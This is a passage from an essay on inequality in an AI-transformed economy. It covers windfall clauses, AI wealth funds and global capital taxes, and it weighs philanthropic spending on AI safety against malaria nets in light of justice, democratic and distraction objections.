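Telic egalitarians care about gaps in well-being, which may be much smaller than gaps in wealth. Suppose the poorest people in some future have $10 million a year and the richest have $10 trillion. If well-being is zero at an income of $500 a year and rises logarithmically from there, the richest have about 2.4 times the well-being of the poorest. Today, someone on $50,000 has almost six times the well-being of someone at the extreme poverty line. The future is therefore more equal as a ratio, though the absolute gap is larger. If η is 2 instead of 1, even the absolute gap almost disappears.

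Zvi would happily accept great wealth and a very long life while other people owned galaxies, but he agrees that people are often right to fear inequality because wealth buys power. People who object to inequality because it lets some people dominate others share this fear. It can apply even when shares are equal, since a dictator could pay every citizen the same generous income and still be able to stop the payments at will.

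The difference affects which policies to support. In 2025 the US government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, with no board seats or voting rights, according to *Wind of change*, an essay on state investment in technology. Such a stake can give the public a share of the profits but no say in what the company does. Someone worried about domination would care more about voting rights, independent courts and whether other countries can run advanced AI without permission.

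### Comparing a fairer future with a safer one

Many longtermists focus on existential catastrophe because they expect futures that avoid it to be about equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects this. A permanent dictator, for example, might never learn what is morally valuable, or might learn it and not care, so the resulting society could be anything from wonderful to terrible. The article divides the value of an action into two parts:

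value = (P₁ − P₀) × V₀ + P₁ × (V₁ − V₀)

P₀ and P₁ are the chances of avoiding existential catastrophe without and with the action, and V₀ and V₁ are the expected values of the future if we avoid it. Suppose a world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioweapons, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable. Creating this government would be a mistake, because it would gain 1% of V₀ from greater safety but lose 5% from the worse future.

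The same formula can compare work on equality with work on preventing extinction. In the earlier egalitarian example, half the population has a well-being of 50, half has 150, and inequality lowers the value per person from 100 to 87.5. If humanity has a 90% chance of survival, permanently removing one hundredth of that inequality without changing total well-being is worth as much as lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.13 percentage points. So an egalitarian could reasonably rank work on equality first if it were likely enough to succeed.

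Permanence matters a great deal here because if later generations would have fixed the problem after one hundredth of humanity's remaining future, solving it now would be worth only about 0.0013 percentage points. The comparison therefore depends mainly on how likely lock-in is and how much a donor can do about it. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes suggestions that are mostly about power, such as delaying irreversible decisions and preventing one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AI. It doesn't argue for equal incomes.

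### Indirect benefits of equality

People who don't think inequality is bad in itself may still want to reduce it because of its effects. *Economic inequality and the long-term future* (Schmidt and Juijn, 2021) examines these effects over three periods. In the short term, the main benefit of reducing inequality is that money does more good for poorer people.

Over the next few centuries, the main question is whether equality slows growth. Studies disagree, but the one Schmidt and Juijn find most promising links a one-point fall in the Gini coefficient (on a scale of 0 to 100) with annual growth about 0.15 percentage points higher in rich countries.

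Schmidt and Juijn's argument about the very long term is more speculative. Inequality may reduce trust, increase political polarization and help elites capture public institutions, which could make countries worse at preventing catastrophes and more likely to fight. It may also raise carbon emissions in rich countries. On the other hand, equality might speed up growth, and with it the development of dangerous technology. Rich donors also fund much of the work on existential risk, though Schmidt and Juijn doubt that modest redistribution of income would stop them.

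They conclude that reducing inequality probably lowers existential risk, but each step in the argument is uncertain. They also limit their analysis to income inequality within rich countries and don't ask whether reducing it is the best way to improve the long-term future. So their findings give a government a further reason to tax AI profits at home, but don't show that a donor should work on global inequality before working on extinction risk directly. Migration by low-skilled workers, for example, can reduce inequality between countries while increasing it within the country they move to.

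### Proposals for sharing the gains

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) compare compensating workers who lose from AI to insurance. If people could have insured themselves before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators, the winners from AI would now be paying the losers. Redistribution can take the place of this missing insurance, and if its costs are low enough, everyone can gain from AI. But in their later paper, they note that no system exists for making such payments across borders and that governments focus on their own citizens.

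The windfall clause would instead rely on AI companies, which would promise in advance to donate part of their profits if those became enormous, for example more than 1% of world GDP, or over a trillion dollars a year. The Future of Humanity Institute intended the clause for an unlikely but extremely disruptive outcome. Making the promise early is sensible, since it costs a company little to promise profits that may never arrive. But the promise would be useless if the company became too powerful for any court to enforce it. Valenti, in *The Intelligence Dividend*, writes that the idea has mostly gone unused, and proposes starting with a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on the electricity that large AI data centres use. At $3, a 100-megawatt centre running all year would pay about $2.6 million.

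The Windfall Trust is a proposed fund that would manage such donations. The Future of Life Institute describes it as belonging to all of humanity, with everyone entitled to a share. According to the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, the fund would pay a basic income to the poorest people first and gradually raise the minimum. Donations of $100 billion a year would come to about $12 for each person alive, or about $123 each if divided only among people in extreme poverty. The trust's planners are still working on its legal structure and governance.

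National funds have more political support. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies and use it to make annual payments to Americans (Leddy, *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*). In one survey, 69% supported a transfer of that size to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). OpenAI has also suggested a public wealth fund, and *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) argues for a British one. In October 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described AI wealth funds as an idea that politicians and think tanks were pitching.

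These funds could make rich countries more equal but would do little for global equality. Cameron puts the value of Sanders's fund at $7 trillion. At a 4% return, it could pay each American a little over $800 a year. The same money would give each person in extreme poverty about $345 a year, adding at least a third to what they live on now.

Sharing computing power would give poor countries the means to use and adapt AI, rather than a share of its profits. In 2024 the UN advisory body on AI proposed a global fund that would include computing power for countries that lack it. The computing power could make these countries less dependent on foreign companies, but chips soon become obsolete, so a single donation would not help for long. Access to a data centre abroad is also easy to withdraw.

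International taxation could raise far more money, and Trammell and Patel think a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to limit inequality after full automation. But it would be hard to enforce, because investors can shift capital to countries with lower taxes, and they can do so faster when returns are higher. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax. By sending all new investment to the other country, the investor could have twice as much capital there as in the first in around a decade if capital earns 5% a year, or in one year if it earns 100%. Albrecht adds that as long as workers still need machines to be productive, a tax that discourages investment lowers wages.

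Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a global minimum tax on capital, and taxes on land and monopoly profits, which discourage investment less. In 2021, more than 135 countries agreed to a 15% minimum tax on large companies' profits. But the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has since won its multinationals an exemption from the main rules.

### Absolute gains and survival

If AI makes poor people much richer and rich people richer still, a prioritarian has little reason to object. An egalitarian who counts the wider gap as a harm faces the levelling down objection again, since stopping AI would narrow the gap but leave everyone poorer. That objection fails if AI leaves poor countries worse off in absolute terms, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's model. Prioritarians would then have their own reason to fund work on sharing the gains, and that reason would be stronger the poorer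 the losers were.

Another reply is that survival should come first because governments can redistribute wealth later but can't bring back the dead. If world income rose tenfold, a 1% tax would fund payments of roughly $1,400 a year to everyone alive, more than today's extreme poverty line. Waiting would therefore do little long-term harm, provided that someone still had the power to collect the tax and a reason to share the revenue. Because of that condition, preventing a permanent concentration of power is more urgent than redistributing money early.

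Work against such a concentration can also reduce existential risk, for instance by making it harder for a small group to use AI to seize control of a government. The aims conflict when safety seems to require limiting who has dangerous technology, since that leaves more power with those who already have it. Present aid has an advantage over both because it can save a child who would otherwise die of malaria this year and can't wait for a global tax. An egalitarian has as much reason as anyone to care about that child, because dying at two is one of the greatest inequalities.

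## Objections from justice to rich-world giving on AI risk

Some critics think that comparing only what a donor's money would achieve leaves out where the money came from, who decides how to spend it, and which problems those people would rather ignore. They object to rich people in rich countries funding work on AI risk while poor people go without bed nets, and some would object even if the AI work saved more lives.

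### Who gives, and to what

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide to careers that do good, ranks the risks from advanced AI above global poverty, partly because they are more neglected. It estimates that only about 1,000 people work on keeping AI aligned with human aims and under control, while governments spend nearly $200 billion a year on aid.

Philanthropic spending on AI safety is still small but growing very fast. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose giving adds up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, though some of this is counted twice because the funders also give to one another. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI safety, security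 and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026.

The sums were much smaller in 2022. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that the FTX Future Fund gave AI safety projects about $32 million that year before its backer, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt. For 2024, it counts about $111 million from all its listed sources, but its definition is narrower than Coefficient Giving's.

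| Funding | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 13 funders | $0.57 billion | $1.85 billion |
| Coefficient Giving's part of that | $0.41 billion | $1 billion |
| GiveWell's grants | $0.42 billion | About $1 billion |
| Government aid for all purposes | $174 billion | 6.9% less |

The figures for GiveWell come from its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Much of that increase comes from the same people who pay for AI safety. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. In July, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a rise from $175 million to $1 billion, so the funder now plans to spend about as much on GiveWell's charities as on AI safety. It calls the rise a one-off surge. It has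 also lowered its standard for health grants by doubling the most it will pay for a year of healthy life, to $100.

Government aid is far larger than either, and it is shrinking. It fell from $215 billion in 2024 to $174 billion in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, according to the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries. The $41 billion fall is 22 times what AI safety funders expect to give this year. OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) projects that government aid for malaria control will be up to 60% lower in 2026 than in 2024. Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) reports that a broader measure of health aid fell by more than a fifth in 2025, to $39 billion.

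New fortunes from AI could change these proportions. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company plans to put a further 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. By one rough estimate, leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving, almost as much as government aid fell in 2025. Nobody knows how donors will divide this money between AI risk, poverty and other causes, or how much of it will materialize, since share prices are volatile.

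### Debts to the poor

Someone who owes you $100 can't settle the debt by giving the money to a better cause. The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that people in rich countries owe the world's poor in roughly this way. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), he points out that international rules let whoever seizes power in a country sell its oil and borrow in its name. These rules reward coups and help keep corrupt rulers in power, while rich countries get the oil. If Pogge is right, part of what rich people call charity is compensation, and it would be wrong to redirect it to AI safety, however many lives that would save.

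A longtermist could give the worst-off less weight than everyone else. In a 2013 doctoral thesis, Nick Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Émile Torres objects, in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, that many poor countries are poor because of colonialism and exploitation, so valuing their people's lives less because of that poverty would add to the original injustice. Beckstead's claim gives a donor little practical reason to stop funding bed nets, since saving a life in a rich country commonly costs at least 200 times as much.

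The philosopher Mathias Risse doubts that the global order harms the poor overall, because poverty has fallen a lot under it. Pogge answers that we should compare the present order with a fairer one that governments could have chosen, not with the past. Even if Pogge is right, the debt to the poor is limited. Suppose we measure it by the United Nations' aid target of 0.7% of national income. Rich countries gave 0.26% in 2025, which leaves a shortfall of about $295 billion a year. Moving all philanthropic money for AI safety into aid would close less than 1% of that gap. Individual donors still owe their own share whatever others do, but a donor who has paid it may spend the rest on AI risk.

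Justice may also require some work on AI risk. On many views, a company wrongs people in Malawi if it exposes them to a risk of death without asking them, even if no disaster happens. People who grew rich from AI companies would then owe the poor protection from that risk. Paying for AI safety wouldn't settle any debt they owe for poverty, just as a factory owner who cleans up a polluted river still owes the workers their wages.

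### Donors who answer to nobody

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the study of existential risk has relied on a small group's moral views, including total utilitarianism and the hope that technology will transform humanity. Few people share this combination of views, yet it affects which dangers count as existential and how much risk seems acceptable. Cremer and Kemp therefore want such judgements to be much more democratic.

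In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich raises a similar problem about large foundations. Customers can abandon a bad company and voters can remove a bad government, but nobody can vote out a foundation. Taxpayers also subsidize foundations. If a deduction saves a donor 35 cents in tax for each dollar given, a $100 million gift costs the public $35 million in revenue. Emma Saunders-Hastings adds, in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), that a gift can be objectionable even when it does good. It may put recipients under the donor's authority, or give the donor too much influence over matters that citizens should decide as equals.

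These worries fit AI safety funding well. Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money on Manifund's list for 2025. To act faster, it now requires active approval from only one person besides the investigator for a typical grant. It approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them.

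But a few donors dominate aid as well. The OECD's *Trends in private philanthropy for sustainable development* reports that the Gates Foundation gave 28% of all philanthropic money for development between 2020 and 2023. The OECD also finds that the foundation gave 55% of the part that went to health, and that only 11% of the philanthropic money that crossed borders went directly to local organisations. So the democratic objection favours cash transfers, because the recipients decide what to buy, but it doesn't by itself favour nets. Nets leave recipients less choice. Still, a household can refuse to use a net, whereas nobody can opt out of an AI law that donor-funded advocates helped to write.

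Reich thinks foundations can serve democracy by paying for long, risky experiments that companies and elected governments avoid, then letting the public decide whether to adopt the results. Early work on AI risk is a fairly good example. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the funder entered the field in 2015, when very few philanthropists took the risks seriously. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that now takes around 100 people at a time. Governments have since begun to pay for such work. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals, which is another reason for governments to take over more of the funding.

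But public funding would answer only part of the objection, because people in poor countries would still have no say in how rich governments spent the money.

### Distraction and vested interests

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary argues that longtermists divert attention from present misery and leave the institutions that cause it unexamined. She thinks this is partly because of their method, since people who add up well-being from an abstract, impartial standpoint will miss injustices that can be understood only through their history, such as those that Indigenous and anti-racist movements protest. She also thinks longtermism attracts rich donors because it doesn't threaten the arrangements that made them rich. For example, she says that when MacAskill and Ord write about climate change, they discuss clean energy and international agreements but hardly consider deeper social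 change.

In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach describe how an investor who fears regulation of a harmful technology could promote thinkers who worry about distant catastrophes, so that the public pays less attention to the harm the technology already does. They say that institutes studying existential risk from AI get much of their money from the billionaires developing it, while researchers studying AI's present harms struggle to find funding.

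Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether worry about catastrophe crowds out worry about present harm. In their survey experiments with 10,800 people, those who read about existential risk from AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Politicians and donors might respond differently, since they have limited time and money to allocate. But there is little sign that concern about AI caused the cuts in aid. The OECD attributes them to tight budgets, defence spending and domestic priorities, and the United States accounted for 70% of the fall in 2025.

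The charge of self-interest fits some funders better than others. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the larger donors, wants speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, which would subject the industry to more regulation. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI and biosecurity companies, but by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, so that it has no financial stake in the policies it supports. It expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The OpenAI Foundation has a much clearer conflict of interest. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values at about $130 billion. If its grantees persuaded governments to restrict OpenAI, the foundation could lose far more than it gave them.

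Some longtermists reply, as in *Response to recent criticisms of EA "longtermist" thinking*, that every priority distracts from others. This is true, but it doesn't answer Crary's complaint about institutions. A better reply is that work on AI risk can change institutions. If a race for profit between a few companies makes AI dangerous, preventing a catastrophe may require changing who controls those companies and what they are allowed to build.

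Crary's argument also counts against funding bed nets. She rejects Peter Singer's proposal that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with each dollar, should return to helping people in need today. In her view, their method hides unjust structures whether they apply it to poverty or to extinction. A donor who agreed with her would probably fund movements for political change rather than bed nets or AI safety research.

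### Many small choices

A single decision to fund AI safety instead of bednets may do nobody serious harm, but many such decisions could add up to serious harm. Hupfer, in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, calls this the Far-Future Priority Objection. She compares these decisions to a law that isn't explicitly discriminatory but moves resources from Group X to Group Y, which may be better off. If Group X is much worse off a decade later, Hupfer thinks one could reasonably say it has suffered serious harm.

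Suppose donors spend $1 billion a year on nets, then each year move 5% of the remaining net budget to AI safety. If nets save one life per $5,000, 10,000 people die in the first year whom the original budget would have saved. After ten years, annual spending on nets has fallen by 40%, and the total number of such deaths is about 475,000.

Longtermists typically answer that their projects can't cause serious harm in the near term. Hupfer thinks appealing to a rule against serious harm won't help them. If causing serious harm is always wrong, then repeatedly putting the future first is wrong, and longtermism fails. If high enough stakes can justify the harm, then tens of trillions of possible future lives will always justify it.

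Her analogy works best if the poor have a claim to the donors' money. Citizens have a claim to fair treatment under the law, so a law that slowly impoverishes them wrongs them. The poor have a similar claim against a foreign donor if something like Pogge's argument succeeds. If it doesn't, the donor has failed to help them, which may still be wrong but is easier to justify than harming them.

The size of the loss also depends on what donors would otherwise have done with the money. According to 80,000 Hours, only 5% of American charitable donations go to international causes. If this year's AI safety money had followed that pattern, less than $100 million would have gone abroad. This reply is much weaker for Coefficient Giving, which provides over half the money and is also a major funder of global health. Its chief executive acknowledges that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions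 across worldviews and funds."

Donors can prevent the gradual loss by reserving a share of their money for people in need today. Hupfer might object that a strict longtermist has no grounds for doing this, but a donor who gives some weight to several moral views does, and Coefficient Giving already divides its money along these lines. Its giving to both causes has grown together so far, though the end of the surge for GiveWell will better show whether it protects both. Coefficient Giving also has a reason to help the poor sooner, because it thinks that advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid. Money for nets may therefore do more good now than later.

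### Certain need and speculative danger

Kaspersen and Wallach contrast the certain gains of helping people today with the uncertain gains of preparing for conjectural dangers. They imagine governments devoting a quarter of all human resources to asteroid defence, which would be absurd, but they agree that some spending on it is sensible. Their example suggests that uncertainty about a danger should limit what we spend on it, but doesn't justify ignoring the danger until we are sure.

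Spending $1.85 billion on nets at $5,000 a life would save 370,000 people. If we count only people now alive, the same sum spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 22,000 to save as many lives in expectation. If that chance is 5%, the work would have to remove about a thousandth of the risk. If it is 0.1%, the work would have to remove about 4.5% of the risk, which is much harder to believe.

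Some safety work might also increase the risk from AI. In the online discussion of *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, one reader argued that research on understanding AI models may increase the danger, partly because developers need some ability to steer AI to make it more useful. If a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is only a fifth of that amount. The possibility of backfiring is a better reason for caution than the fact that no trial can measure the risk. It also gives donors a reason to favour projects that are unlikely to backfire, such as independent tests of AI systems.

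Singer offers a way to avoid the gamble. In a passage that Crary quotes, he says that if we live at a decisive moment in history, helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to improve the outcome as almost anything else, and if we don't, it will still have been a good thing to do. Saving children from malaria is good whatever happens with AI, but it probably won't make AI safer if the danger comes soon, because a two-year-old saved by a bed net this year will still be a child in ten years.

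### If the risk is high

If the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years were 20%, and further safety work could lower it appreciably, the danger would no longer be too speculative to compete with malaria. Hupfer's objection would also be much weaker, because the argument for AI work could rest on people now alive, including the poor, without appealing to trillions of future lives. People could not call the work a distraction from present problems if everyone had a one in five chance of dying within a decade.

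If people in rich countries gave to AI risk instead, the poor would still have any claims to compensation they have now, but an emergency can change when a debt is due. Someone who owes you money may spend it on fighting a fire that threatens both your houses, and will still owe it to you afterwards. By the same reasoning, spending on AI risk can excuse a delay in compensation only if it helps to reduce the risk.

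The democratic objection becomes stronger as the risk rises, because a few donors and companies are then making decisions that everyone's life depends on. A conflict of interest like the OpenAI Foundation's also becomes more dangerous. Both problems are reasons to pay for more of the work with public money, publish the grants and give people in poor countries a say in how much risk AI developers may take, but not reasons to buy bed nets instead of reducing the risk.

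Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, notes that some critics reject longtermism on moral grounds without looking closely at the facts. Critics who care about the present poor need to look closely at the facts about AI risk, because the size of the danger and the chance of reducing it affect what would help the poor most. If the danger is great but no donation can reduce it, they should buy malaria nets, which can at least give children more years of life before a catastrophe.
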